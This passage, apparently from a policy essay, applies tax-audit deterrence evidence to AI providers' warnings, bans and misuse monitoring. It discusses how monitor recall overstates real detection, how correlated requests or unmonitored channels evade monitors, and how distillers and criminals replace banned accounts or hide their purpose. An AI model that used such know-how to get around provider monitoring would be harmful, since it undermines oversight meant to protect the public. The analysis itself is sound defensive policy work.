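Much of the fall in compliance came from the way such experiments work, because many participants declare either everything or nothing. Someone who declared everything before an audit can only declare the same or less after it, and someone who declared nothing cannot declare less in a round without an audit. Both limits make audits look less effective than they are. When Kasper and Rablen removed these cases, compliance rose after an audit even in the group with a known risk, although participants there still underestimated the chance of another audit.

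People in the third group could learn the most from an audit, since being audited meant that most others were declaring more than they were. They could also reduce their risk by declaring more. Their behaviour was the most like that of real taxpayers, who usually know that a suspicious return attracts attention.

This leaves resentment as the least understood explanation. Participants in Vienna earned between €14 and €21 on average and knew that the audits were part of a game, so they had much less reason to be angry than someone who loses a business account over a false positive.

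### What carries over to warnings and bans

Audited taxpayers have to keep filing returns with the same authority. Users who get a warning from an AI provider can also keep using the service, so the provider can see whether their behaviour improves. Studies of audited taxpayers therefore provide a good deal of evidence about warnings. They provide very little about permanent bans, which remove users or send them to another account or company.

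Warnings are most likely to help people who did not realise they were breaking a rule. For example, someone testing the security of a client's website may not know that Anthropic requires the owner's authorisation. A notice that names the rule and explains what would be acceptable could help that person, as the Norwegian letter helped confused taxpayers. The Danish results give less reason to expect a notice to reform someone who broke the rule on purpose.

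Nobody has published figures on how many misusers are merely confused. A provider could be tempted to judge its warnings by how many people respond to them, which would favour warning the confused. Christiansen found that tax authorities could increase revenue by 87% if they targeted people likely to respond to an audit instead of those likely to owe the most at first. Christiansen also warned that this would shift audits towards more honest taxpayers, which the public might consider unfair. An AI provider that took the same approach would also spend less effort on the people who do the most harm.

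Like a narrow audit, a warning can backfire by making further misuse look safer. A user might expect a provider to notice 20% of forbidden requests, make 50 of them, and get a warning about only one, which suggests a detection rate of 2%. If the user gives equal weight to the old belief and the new evidence, the perceived detection rate falls from 20% to 11%.

To avoid this, a provider could review the whole account before sending a warning and mention everything it finds. Telling the user that reviewers found 30 breaches of a particular rule since March would make the review look thorough without revealing how they found them. This review would take more of the reviewers' time than an automatic notice, and it would not help if the provider really had missed most of the breaches.

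Like a tax office after an audit, a provider that has reviewed an account knows how it is normally used and can watch for a return to the forbidden activity. This should work best for a business that uses a model for the same task every day, much as an audit stays useful longest for steady income such as a pension. It should work less well for private users, whose requests vary far more. The provider also loses this advantage if the user opens a new account that it cannot connect to the old one, so it may learn more from a misuser it warns than from one it bans.

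Providers could copy the most successful rule in the Vienna experiment by making scrutiny depend on behaviour. For example, Anthropic could tell repeat violators that the stricter filters it may apply to them would relax after a period without violations. This would give violators a reason to follow the rules, though some would probably just wait out the period or use another account in the meantime.

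It is much harder to predict how long a warning's effect would last. Five years of better tax reporting covers only about five returns, and an AI user can make that many requests in a few minutes. So the tax studies cannot show whether a warning would work for months or only until the user next tried something forbidden and got an answer.

Lawful users whom a provider flags by mistake are in a similar position to taxpayers whom an audit clears, and most of the better evidence suggests that those taxpayers carry on as before. This offers some reassurance that false alarms do not turn honest people into rule-breakers, but it does not show whether false alarms drive customers to another provider.

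The table lists common enforcement steps with the closest evidence from taxation.

| Enforcement step | Can the user carry on? | What the tax evidence can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that explains the rule | Yes | Whether people who made a mistake improve, as in the Norwegian audits and letters |
| Automatic notice about one request | Yes | Whether a narrow check makes people feel safer, as in Rwanda |
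| Closer monitoring that the user does not know about | Yes | How long information from a past review stays useful, as in the UK |
| Temporary suspension | Yes, after a delay | Whether a penalty adds anything to a warning, though only by a loose comparison with fines |
| Flag reversed after a review or an appeal | Yes | Whether people who did nothing wrong become less careful |
| Permanent ban | Only through another account or provider | Almost nothing |
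| Referral to the police | Depends on the case | Almost nothing |

A provider could fill some of these gaps with an experiment on users it has already caught. It would refuse every forbidden request it detected but choose at random what to tell the user. Some would see only the refusal, some would also get an explanation of the rule, and others would get a warning that they could lose their account if they broke the rules again. If the explanation reduced later breaches as much as the warning did, most of these users had probably misunderstood the rule. If only the warning worked, fear would be the more likely reason they complied. The provider would have to exclude anyone who seemed dangerous, so it would learn nothing about the people it most needs to stop.

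## What happens when people are told the detection rate

A warning leaves people to guess how likely they are to get caught next time, but a provider could tell them by publishing its detection rate. In Becker's model, this would strengthen deterrence if people had guessed too low and weaken it if they had guessed too high. Tax authorities rarely reveal the odds of an audit, but a few have let researchers include them in letters to taxpayers. The recipients did not always react as the model predicts.

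### Fewer audits expected, more tax paid

In August 2015, Uruguay's tax authority sent certified letters to small and medium-sized firms. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) tracked how much value-added tax (VAT) 20,440 of them went on to pay. The authority could check the firms' paper invoices only through an audit, so any firm that evaded VAT had good reason to care about the odds of being audited.

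In the main part of the experiment, the authority randomly assigned 16,392 firms to one of four letters.

| Letter | Firms | What it added to the basic letter | VAT paid in the first year, compared with the basic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,064 | Nothing | – |
| Odds and penalty | 10,272 | The chance of an audit within three years, and the usual penalty for evasion | +7.0% |
| Targeting | 2,039 | A statement that evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | +7.1% |
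| Public goods | 2,017 | A list of schools, police cars and other things that less evasion would pay for | +5.1% |

In a 2021 appendix, Bérgolo and colleagues reproduce the letters in full. Even the basic one said that the authority could inspect firms and did so routinely. Since every firm had read something about audits, the 7% increase came from the added paragraph. In the second year, the effects of both audit letters fell by about half, and the effect of the public-goods letter disappeared.

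The letters that gave the odds of an audit put them at 11.7% on average. In a survey nine months later, firms that had received these letters estimated the chance at 35.2%, while firms whose letters gave no odds estimated it at 40.7%. Both groups were almost exactly right about the penalty. Giving the odds therefore seems to have made an audit look less likely, yet the firms that received them paid more tax, which is the opposite of what Becker's model predicts.

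The researchers also tested whether firms paid more tax when their letter stated higher odds of an audit. Because they could not invent figures, they calculated each firm's odds from a random sample of 50 similar firms. By chance, one firm might be told 8% and a nearly identical firm 15%. The stated odds ranged from 2% to 25%, and the stated penalties from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax. Neither the odds nor the penalties visibly affected payments. Each extra percentage point in the odds changed payments by −0.06%, whereas the researchers' preferred version of the standard model predicted an increase of about 4.5%.

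The authority already considered the other 4,048 firms high-risk. It told half of them that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance, and it committed to those rates. The firms with the higher odds paid about 5% more, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

### Scarecrows and other explanations

Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that audits work like scarecrows, by frightening people who do not calculate the danger. They draw on a psychological theory called risk-as-feelings, which holds that frightened people react to the possibility of a bad outcome and largely ignore its probability (probability neglect). This would explain why firms paid more tax after reading about audits, even though they came to expect fewer of them, and why the stated odds did not matter.

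The researchers considered several other explanations. One is that firms might forget about audits until something reminds them. But a reminder should wear off quickly, and payments stayed higher for about a year. A reminder of a 25% risk should also have had more effect than a reminder of a 2% risk. Another is that the person who opened the letter didn't decide how much tax to pay. That could explain why the stated odds made no difference, but not why the letter had any effect. It is also less likely in small firms, and more than three-quarters of these firms had five employees or fewer.

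The survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Only 502 firms answered the question about audits, 365 that had been told the odds and 137 that had not. About 42% of the second group answered exactly 50%, which people sometimes choose when they have no idea. Without those answers, that group's average falls to 34.1%, still almost three times the true figure. Bérgolo and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect might run the other way. Firms that had started paying more tax might have expected fewer audits because the authority concentrates on suspected evaders.

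The finding that firms ignored the stated odds does not depend on the survey, but it rules out only a strong response to those odds. At the upper end of the researchers' margin of error, raising the stated odds from 2% to 25% would increase payments by almost 10%, which is more than the whole effect of the letter. Firms may therefore have been frightened by the letter and also have given some weight to the odds.

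An AI provider could copy the targeting letter without publishing a detection rate. It could tell users, if it is true, that an account with one confirmed breach is much more likely to be reviewed. In Uruguay, a statement of this kind worked as well as stating the odds of an audit.

### Whether higher odds deter more

Uruguay's main letters stated odds of at most 25%. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024), in *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?*, tested a much wider range in Bulgaria, where many employers pay part of their workers' wages in cash to avoid payroll tax. In July 2017 the tax authority emailed randomly chosen firms that it had selected them for a special investigation. It told them they had a 1%, 10%, 40% or 60% chance of an audit in the following months, and then audited firms at those rates. It told other firms only that there was "a chance" of an audit, and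 sent a control group neutral information about filing taxes.

The table shows how much more in wages firms reported each month than the control group did. One US dollar was worth about two leva.

| Announced chance of an audit | Firms | Extra wages reported, first four months | Same, as a percentage | Percentage over ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,908 | 298 leva | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2,810 | 112 leva | 2.0% | 1.9% |
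| 40% | 1,124 | 437 leva | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 650 | 665 leva | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Not specified | 2,757 | 216 leva | 3.3% | 2.4% |

Firms told 40% or 60% responded more, and for longer, than firms told 1% or 10%. But firms told 10% responded less than firms told 1%, and the response in percentage terms was no larger at 60% than at 40%. The differences between the four groups were also not statistically significant, partly because so few firms were told the highest odds.

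Doerrenberg and colleagues nevertheless see the results as evidence against probability neglect. Their main evidence is that the firms told 60% reported 443 leva more a month than those given no figure, a difference that only just meets a lenient standard of statistical significance. In percentage terms the gap was 1.8%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also checked whether the audits themselves caused the larger responses by leaving out each firm's returns from the time of its audit onwards, and the results barely changed.

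If firms only calculate their risk, it is hard to explain why those told the chance was 1% reported more. In a separate survey, similar firms put their chance of some kind of inspection at 47%, while the authority's own figures implied about 6%. A firm that expected a 47% chance and then learned it was 1% should have felt safer and reported less. The scarecrow explanation does predict the increase. However, the firms may have thought the special investigation was in addition to the usual inspections, in which case even 1% would have raised their estimate.

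Earlier experiments are inconclusive. In a German trial on a local church tax, which Bérgolo and colleagues review, letters stating odds of 10%, 20% and 50% had indistinguishable effects. In the Danish experiment, raising the stated chance from 50% to 100% increased reported income by only 0.025%, but third parties had already reported most of that income.

In these trials, telling people about audits had a clearer effect than the size of the stated odds. If the odds matter, the Bulgarian results suggest they matter most when they are high, so a provider that catches 3% of breaches has less to gain from announcing its rate than one that catches nearly all of them.

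### Odds that people can check for themselves

AI users can test a claim about detection for themselves, unlike a Uruguayan firm. Laboratory experiments are closer to AI users' situation, because participants make the same decision many times and see what happens.

In *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*, Alm, Jackson and McKee had 326 students play a tax game for 30 rounds. In each round the students earned money by sorting numbers, decided how much of it to declare and paid 35% tax on that amount. The chance of an audit was 5%, 10%, 30% or 40%, depending on the session. If an audit caught students hiding income, they paid the tax they owed on it plus a fine of 150% of that tax. Some groups knew the chance of an audit, while others had to infer it from experience.

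Students who knew the audit rate declared 51.5% of their income on average, compared with 59.4% in groups that had to guess it. The gap was larger in sessions where students could message one another about their audits, at 51.6% against 64.9%. This fits Becker's model. Hiding a dollar saved 35 cents in tax, while an audit cost 87.5 cents in tax and fine, so cheating paid on average at any audit rate below 40%. The rate was below that in most sessions, so students who were told the true rate could expect to profit from cheating.

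The researchers got a different result when they adjusted for differences such as income, age and sex. In that analysis, announcing the odds raised compliance by 6.7 percentage points. The estimated effect depends on the rate announced, so announcing high odds may have raised compliance while announcing low odds may have lowered it. The published version, *Getting the word out* (2009), favours announcing enforcement plans in advance. The raw averages are a reason to be cautious about that advice when the true rate is low.

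The researchers also told some groups how many people had been audited in the previous round and how much those people had paid in fines. This information lowered the average share of income declared among students who already knew the odds of an audit, but raised it among those who didn't. News of a few audits may alarm people who have no idea of the risk but reassure people who had feared worse. An AI provider that publishes ban totals could see the same split among its users.

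### What the rate reveals about other people

A detection rate also shows how often people get away with breaking the rules. If a provider reports that it caught 3,000 breaches, with a detection rate of 3%, readers can work out that about 97,000 others went undetected. Some may conclude that the rule is not worth following, whatever their own chance of getting caught.

In *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the preventive effect of ignorance", 1968), the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that ignorance of other people's offences helps to prevent more of them. In *"The Preventive Effect of Ignorance" on the Compliance with Social Norms*, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut summarise his argument that people underestimate how often others break the rules and that this mistake keeps the rules stable. If all the tax evasion, fare dodging, bribery and adultery came to light,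 people might stop seeing the norms against them as legitimate.

The argument depends on people guessing too low, but *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013) tested what happens when they guess too high. In each round, 240 participants rolled a die 12 times in private and reported the results. The computer picked one roll per round, and participants earned the number they had reported for it in Swiss francs, or nothing if they had reported a six. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest players would have reported two fives in 12 rolls on average. Participants reported more than four.

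Participants estimated what the others in their group of ten had reported. Only some then learned the true figures. Rauhut used the excess of reported fives to estimate how many people lied.

| Belief about others' lying | Liars among those not told the truth | Liars among those told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Too high | 56.3% | 21.8% |

Lying doubled among people who had underestimated how common lying was and fell by more than half among people who had overestimated it. When Rauhut combined the two groups, the information had no statistically clear effect, because the opposite reactions largely cancelled out.

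The experiment could not assign people their beliefs, and those who lied most also expected the most lying from others. Rauhut classified participants again in each round, so the information could have affected who counted as an underestimator. The reversal is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

A field trial had a similar result. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2009) varied the letters sent to people suspected of not paying television licence fees. A legal threat that stressed a high risk of detection increased compliance. Information about how other people behaved had no effect overall, but it increased compliance in places where people believed evasion was common.

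How strongly people follow others also depends on the rule. Engel's *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* found that participants broke a rule more often, and more seriously, when they learned that more of their peers had broken it. When Engel described realistic offences to people, the effect was strongest for speeding and weaker for tax evasion. Opp, another sociologist, questions whether Popitz's effect is plausible in general, and tries to work out when false beliefs protect a norm and when accurate ones do.

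AI users rarely see what other people ask a model, so they could overestimate or underestimate misuse. Suppose they think that one user in ten tries to generate fake reviews. If the true figure is one in a thousand, publishing it might strengthen respect for the rule. Publishing might weaken that respect if users think almost nobody does it and the true figure is one in ten. A provider could run a short survey to learn what its users believe before it published anything. Rauhut's players faced no punishment, however, so the experiment shows only how information affects respect for a rule. Any effect on people's fear of getting caught would be additional.

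### What a monitor's recall measures

Providers seldom know their true detection rate, because they cannot count the breaches they miss. What developers can measure more easily is the performance of a safety monitor in tests. Some report it in system cards, the documents that describe how they evaluated a new model. A common measure is recall:

recall = test breaches flagged ÷ all test breaches

If a monitor flags 90 of the 100 forbidden requests a developer tests it on, its recall is 90%. A misuser's real chance of getting caught is likely to differ from that figure for several reasons, though a reader could easily assume it is also 90%.

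Test breaches may be easier to recognise than real ones, especially if real misusers hide their purpose. The monitor may cover only some products or customers. A flag may also block an answer without leading to action against the account, and reviewers may never look at the flag or may decide it was a mistake.

Suppose that a monitor with 90% recall in tests flags only 60% of real breaches where it runs, and that it runs on 70% of the provider's traffic. It then flags 42% of all breaches. If staff review half of those flags and close the account in 80% of the cases they review, the chance that a forbidden request leads to a ban is

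0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168

or about 17%. All these numbers are invented, but they show how 90%, 42% and 17% could each describe the same monitor accurately. If the monitor blocks every request it flags, 42% matters most to someone who wants an answer, while 17% matters most to someone who wants to keep the account.

Recall also applies only to the kind of misuse tested. A monitor that recognises nearly all requests about biological weapons may be useless against romance scams. Separate figures for each kind of misuse would be more accurate, though they could reveal the monitor's weak spots.

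A high recall figure may still deter people who mistake it for the chance of getting caught. A provider that encouraged the mistake would be deceiving its users. Bérgolo and colleagues avoided deception by telling each firm where its figures came from. A developer could do the same in a system card by explaining which breaches it tested and what normally happens after a flag.

### From one request to fifty

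Recall also says nothing about how many requests a misuser makes, and the risk builds up with each one. If each request has a separate chance d of detection, the chance of catching at least one of n requests is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d at 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 requests and 92% after 50.

These figures hold only if the requests are independent, meaning that missing one does not make the monitor more likely to miss the next. But one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks for fake reviews in ordinary marketing language will probably use the same language the next day, and a monitor that missed the first request may well miss the next. The table compares four hypothetical providers, each of which detects 5% of the forbidden requests it monitors.

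| How detection works | Chance of catching a misuser within 50 requests |
|---|---|
| Every request has a separate 5% chance | 92% |
| The monitor catches 10% of requests from half of all misusers and none from the others | 50% |
| The monitor always recognises 5% of misusers and never recognises the others | 5% |
| Every monitored request has a separate 5% chance, but 40% of misusers use only unmonitored channels | 55% |

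The rate per request does not show which of these providers a misuser is facing. To find out, a provider would have to follow individual misusers over time, including some its monitor had missed, and count how many it eventually caught.

The 92% figure also sounds more threatening than it is to a misuser who calculates the expected cost. At 5% per request, a misuser is first detected after an average of 20 requests. If detection costs them a $20 account, each request costs an average of $1, which is also 5% of $20. Announcing the cumulative chance would therefore change a calculating misuser's mind only if they had not already worked it out. It could have a larger effect on people who react to the thought of getting caught, although the Uruguayan results suggest that a higher number might not frighten them more than a lower one.

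### When users expect too much

Uruguayan firms expected more than three times as many audits as they faced. AI users might make a similar mistake. Suppose they think a provider detects 20% of forbidden requests when it actually detects 3%, and anyone caught loses a $20 account. Suppose also that a thousand people are each considering a single breach, and that the benefits they would get from it are spread evenly between $0 and $10.

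Before the provider publishes anything, people expect a breach to cost them 20% of $20, or $4, so the 400 who would gain less than that are deterred. The table shows what happens if the provider then publishes the true detection rate.

| | Nothing published | Users give the figure half weight | Users fully believe the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived detection rate | 20% | 11.5% | 3% |
| Benefit that makes a breach worthwhile | $4.00 | $2.30 | $0.60 |
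| Deterred | 400 | 230 | 60 |
| Attempted | 600 | 770 | 940 |
| Caught | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Succeed | 582 | 747 | 912 |

If everyone believes the figure, successful breaches rise by 57%, although the provider's monitoring is no worse than before. Bans also rise, from 18 to 28, so the provider might seem to be enforcing its rules more strictly. To bring successful breaches back to 582 while still telling the truth, the provider would have to raise its detection rate from 3% to about 16%.

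The damage would be smaller if users revised their beliefs as little as the Uruguayan firms did. When told the odds, those firms closed only about a fifth of the gap between what they believed and the truth. If users did the same, the detection rate they perceived would fall from 20% to about 17%, and successful breaches would rise by 11%. If users ignored probabilities, the announcement would do no harm and might remind some that the provider was watching.

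Publishing a 3% detection rate would help slightly if users had expected a lower one. If they had believed the rate was 1%, the number deterred would rise from 20 to 60, and successful breaches would fall by only 4%. At low detection rates, a provider could therefore lose far more from disclosure than it could gain.

Keeping the detection rate secret may only delay the loss of deterrence. Someone who believes the rate is 20% should expect only about an 11% chance of making ten forbidden requests without being detected. If they make ten and nothing happens, they will probably start to doubt the rate, unless they suspect that the provider is delaying its bans. Because persistent misusers can learn this way that the rate is low, publishing it would mainly inform people who have never tried to break the rules and are still deterred because they overestimate it.

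## Whether a ban costs a misuser anything

However likely detection is, it deters nobody who loses nothing by getting caught, and for most misusers the worst sanction is a ban.

A ban costs a misuser no more than the cheapest way of carrying on without the account. One way is to replace the account, at a cost r that includes money and effort. Another is to switch to a different model. If the misuser expects to gain v from the banned service and a from the best alternative, switching costs v − a. The sanction s in Becker's model is the smaller of the two:

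s = min(r, v − a)

For example, a scammer might expect to make $1,000 with one provider's model and $900 with the best alternative. If a replacement account costs $20, a ban costs the scammer $20. If the provider made replacement accounts impossible to get, a ban would cost $100, because the scammer would switch to the alternative. If the alternative improved until it earned the scammer $990, a ban would cost at most $10, whatever the provider did.

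### Names that cost nothing to replace

The theory of replaceable accounts predates chatbots. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how people on the internet could trust one another when anyone could escape a bad reputation by choosing a new name.

In their model, participants meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what a person has done under their current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

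With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Participants cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, so a cheater gains a point now but loses at least one in the next round. When participants can change names freely, this threat doesn't deter cheating, because a cheater can return under a new name as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

Participants could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious person would ruin the game for everyone. A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". They have to cooperate with established participants, who sometimes cheat them in return. An established name is then worth keeping, because anyone who drops it has to pay again. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the average participant gets

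1 − α/(2 − α)

points a round, where α is the share of participants who leave and are replaced each round. If a tenth leave each round, the average is about 0.95 points, compared with 1 point under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better, so some mistreatment of honest newcomers is an unavoidable cost of free names.

An AI provider has more power than the participants in this game because it can close accounts. But it has the same difficulty with newcomers. If it can't tell a new customer from a banned one who has returned, anything it does to make returning harder will also make joining harder.

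### Dues, fees and deposits

A provider could make bans a stronger deterrent by limiting what new accounts can do. If full access came only after 30 days, a scam gang that could make $100 a day with it would lose up to $3,000 every time it had to start again. A casual misuser who would gain $1 a day would lose up to $30. Unlike the fixed price of an account, this loss grows with the misuser's potential gain.

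But honest customers, who probably far outnumber misusers, would also have to wait. An organised group could avoid the delay by keeping spare accounts that had already completed it. Friedman and Resnick warn that charging everyone the same dues can drive some people away and still fail to stop those who gain most from cheating.

They make the same objection to entry fees. In their example, money matters a hundred times less to rich participants than to poor ones. Cheating once gains 1 point, so a fee must take at least 1 point from rich participants to deter them. The same fee would take at least 100 points from poor participants, who can expect to gain only about 10 from the whole game and would stay away. Similarly, an account price high enough to deter a criminal gang would exclude most students.

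A refundable deposit would be easier on honest users. Friedman and Resnick mention this option only in a footnote, because it needs a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, and internet users often distrust such authorities. An AI provider already makes those decisions. If it held a $480 deposit on top of the $20 price of an account, a 2% chance of detection would raise the expected cost of each forbidden request from 40 cents to $10, provided the misuser could not switch to another model.

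Many lawful users could not spare $480, though, and a wrongly banned user would lose the deposit as well as the account. The provider would also profit from every ban, which would give it a reason to find violations. It could remove that incentive by giving forfeited deposits to charity.

### Misusers who come back

The Russian operation Stop News shows that a ban does not necessarily end a campaign. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and a year later reported banning a new set of accounts working for it. The new accounts produced material for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. They also wrote adverts for Russian businesses, and OpenAI thinks a marketing company was probably behind the operation. A company that runs campaigns for paying clients has a good reason to replace banned accounts.

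The operation achieved little after it returned. In August 2025, its main account on X had 172 followers, and the account's most popular post had four retweets. The ban may not have caused this failure, but the case shows that a returning misuser does not always do much harm.

The largest known case involves distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them.

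The developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The figure of 24,000 therefore includes many accounts open at the same time and does not show how often anyone returned after a ban.

Even so, a rough calculation gives an idea of how little a ban costs at this scale. If Anthropic had banned all 24,000 accounts and each had cost an invented $20 to replace, the total would be $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. A company developing a commercial model could treat that as an ordinary expense. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so the bans had evidently not disrupted its work much.

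Anthropic also named the three companies and traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Such publicity can hurt more than a ban because a company can replace an account more easily than its name. The company might lose customers or partners, or attract the attention of governments. It is unclear whether any of the three suffered in this way. A scam gang without a public name would have much less to fear from publicity.

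### Misusers who go elsewhere

Some misusers banned by one provider later turn up at another. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. Anthropic later exposed an operation that used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the group behind A2Z. The group may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, which would be displacement, or it may have used both companies' models all along.

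The groups OpenAI bans increasingly use several models at once. One set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and looked into what DeepSeek could automate. OpenAI reports that the Chinese operation behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister also used models running on its own computers. When a provider bans groups like these, they lose one of several tools.

Attackers can also use AI without holding an account that a provider could ban. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes NCSC officials saying that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download and run an open model, so there is no account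 to close. A reseller's customers have no accounts of their own with the provider. If the provider bans the reseller, they may notice only a short interruption or a higher price.

The NCSC's warning is evidence that good alternatives exist, but not that bans drive people to them, because the NCSC did not say that these attackers had been banned from anywhere. The warning does suggest that the alternatives have improved. Hughes and colleagues, whose forum data ended in December 2025, found that models people could run themselves were generally much less capable than commercial ones. A year later, the NCSC described open models as capable enough for attacks on organisations in several sectors.

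How much a misuser loses from a ban also depends on the task. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. An attacker looking for well-known flaws may do almost as well with the second-best model, which would make v − a small. Someone who needed the strongest model for a difficult task would lose more.

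A misuser loses even less from a ban if their access was stolen. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a provider cancels a stolen key, it takes away access the thief never paid for and disrupts the customer who owned the key.

### The misusers who gave up

These cases, which make bans look almost useless, are a biased sample. A threat report can describe a returning misuser only if the provider caught them again, so it leaves out people who gave up after a ban and people who returned unnoticed.

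Two hypothetical providers show how much this could matter. Each bans 100 groups and later publishes ten cases of groups that came back.

| | Most groups give up | Most groups return |
|---|---|---|
| Groups banned | 100 | 100 |
| Return | 20 | 90 |
| Caught again and reported | 10 | 10 |
| Return unnoticed | 10 | 80 |
| Do not return | 80 | 10 |

Two providers could each report ten banned groups that returned, even if bans kept away eight times as many groups at one as at the other. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. The few it describes as having returned give a minimum number, but they can't be used to calculate how often banned networks return. Providers also choose notable cases to publish, so they leave out small-time fraudsters who quietly stopped.

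A provider could estimate the true rate with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose it bans 1,000 people and then looks for them among its new customers in two independent ways. The first search finds 40 of them, the second finds 30, and 12 people appear in both. The second search therefore found 12 of the 40 people found by the first, or 30%. If it also found 30% of everyone who returned, its total of 30 implies that about 100 people came back.

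The two searches together would have found only 58 of those 100. The estimate would likely still be too low, because the most careful misusers would probably evade both searches. It also could not distinguish people who had stopped from those who had moved to a competitor. Providers would have to compare their records to count the people who had moved.

### What offenders say about being watched

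People who discuss crime online sometimes say what they fear. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 conversations about AI from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. Some of these forums, unlike those Hughes and colleagues studied, admitted members only by invitation or after vetting.

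The researchers worked with Flare, a company that monitors such forums. They used its AI search tool to find 12,707 threads on the malicious use of AI, then read summaries of the threads and discarded most as irrelevant. They also excluded threads about sexual images or automated cryptocurrency trading, and threads that only listed AI tools. They sorted the content of the remaining conversations into themes by hand.

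Experienced members knew that AI companies could monitor what they wrote. They broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively cooperated with the police, and they warned others that no online model was truly private. One member advised people to start every chatbot conversation by imagining that they had been summoned to an investigator's office.

These people clearly thought detection was possible, and they feared something worse than losing an account. But they usually advised revealing less rather than stopping. Other members preferred models they could run themselves, partly because nobody could monitor that use. A few rejected AI altogether, but they gave reasons such as professional pride or the poor quality of its code.

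Fear of a ban can reduce harm even if it only makes misusers more careful, though careful misusers are also harder to catch. A misuser who hides the purpose of a request may get a less useful answer, and one who switches to a weaker model loses some of its benefit. In June 2025, one forum member insisted that a model on a home computer would never have even 1% of the power of a commercial one. That was an exaggeration, but it suggests that leaving the commercial services felt like a sacrifice at the time. As open models improve, misusers give up less by switching to them.

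Worries about security were also a minor topic, making up 3.2% of what the researchers coded, compared with 12.8% for ways around safety features. These percentages describe the conversations the researchers selected, not the views of cybercriminals in general.

The forums also have a selection problem, since somebody who gave up AI out of fear has little reason to keep posting about it. Posters may not do what they say they do. Some posts probably came from undercover police or security analysts, who might have their own reasons for telling criminals that AI companies are watching.

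The forums also give a rough idea of what a replacement account costs. One seller asked $80 for an account with an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month. If such offers are genuine, a ban can cost a criminal less than it costs an honest subscriber. A provider could track these prices, much as Hughes and colleagues suggested for safeguards. A rising price would suggest that accounts had become harder to replace, although many offers are scams and a single advert proves little.

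Offenders also distrusted AI services made for criminals. They suspected that some were police traps or contained hidden ways of stealing their data, and they dismissed many as poor products with good marketing. Because of this distrust, an offender loses more by leaving a mainstream provider. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could increase the distrust by flooding criminal markets with fake products or planting stories about people whom AI services had exposed. An AI company that joined in would take a risk, because its lawful users also need to believe what it says about monitoring.

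### Penalties that follow the person

A ban would hurt a misuser more if it applied to the person instead of the account. The obvious way to do this is to check identities, but some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, who may not want anyone they know to learn of their illness. Many people ask chatbots equally private questions.

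As a compromise, Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the certificate without seeing the name on it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A provider could ban the certificate without learning whose it was, and users without one could still have limited access. If several AI companies accepted the same certificates and shared their bans, a ban by one could apply at all of them.

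The scheme works only if nobody can steal, buy or borrow somebody else's certificate. It would also be weak against large organisations. The Chinese operation that OpenAI uncovered had at least hundreds of staff, each of whom could have obtained a genuine certificate. Although the scheme would make a ban harder to escape, it would also make it harder to refer misusers to the police, because it protects users' privacy by hiding their identities from the provider.

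Providers already share information about the people they ban. OpenAI exchanges information with industry partners, and Anthropic shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI says that information it exchanged with Meta about scammers contributed to further investigations and enforcement, which is good evidence that sharing helps companies find misusers. Sharing may not deter misusers, however, because they may not know about it.

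If providers automatically honoured one another's bans, they would remove some of the alternatives that let banned users carry on. They would also make mistakes much more expensive. To use invented figures, a firm banned by mistake might lose $5,000 while it moves to a competitor, but $50,000 if no competitor will accept it. A criminal who can run an open model would lose no more than before. Providers could limit the damage by sharing evidence instead of verdicts, so that each company makes its own decision and one company's error does not spread to the rest.

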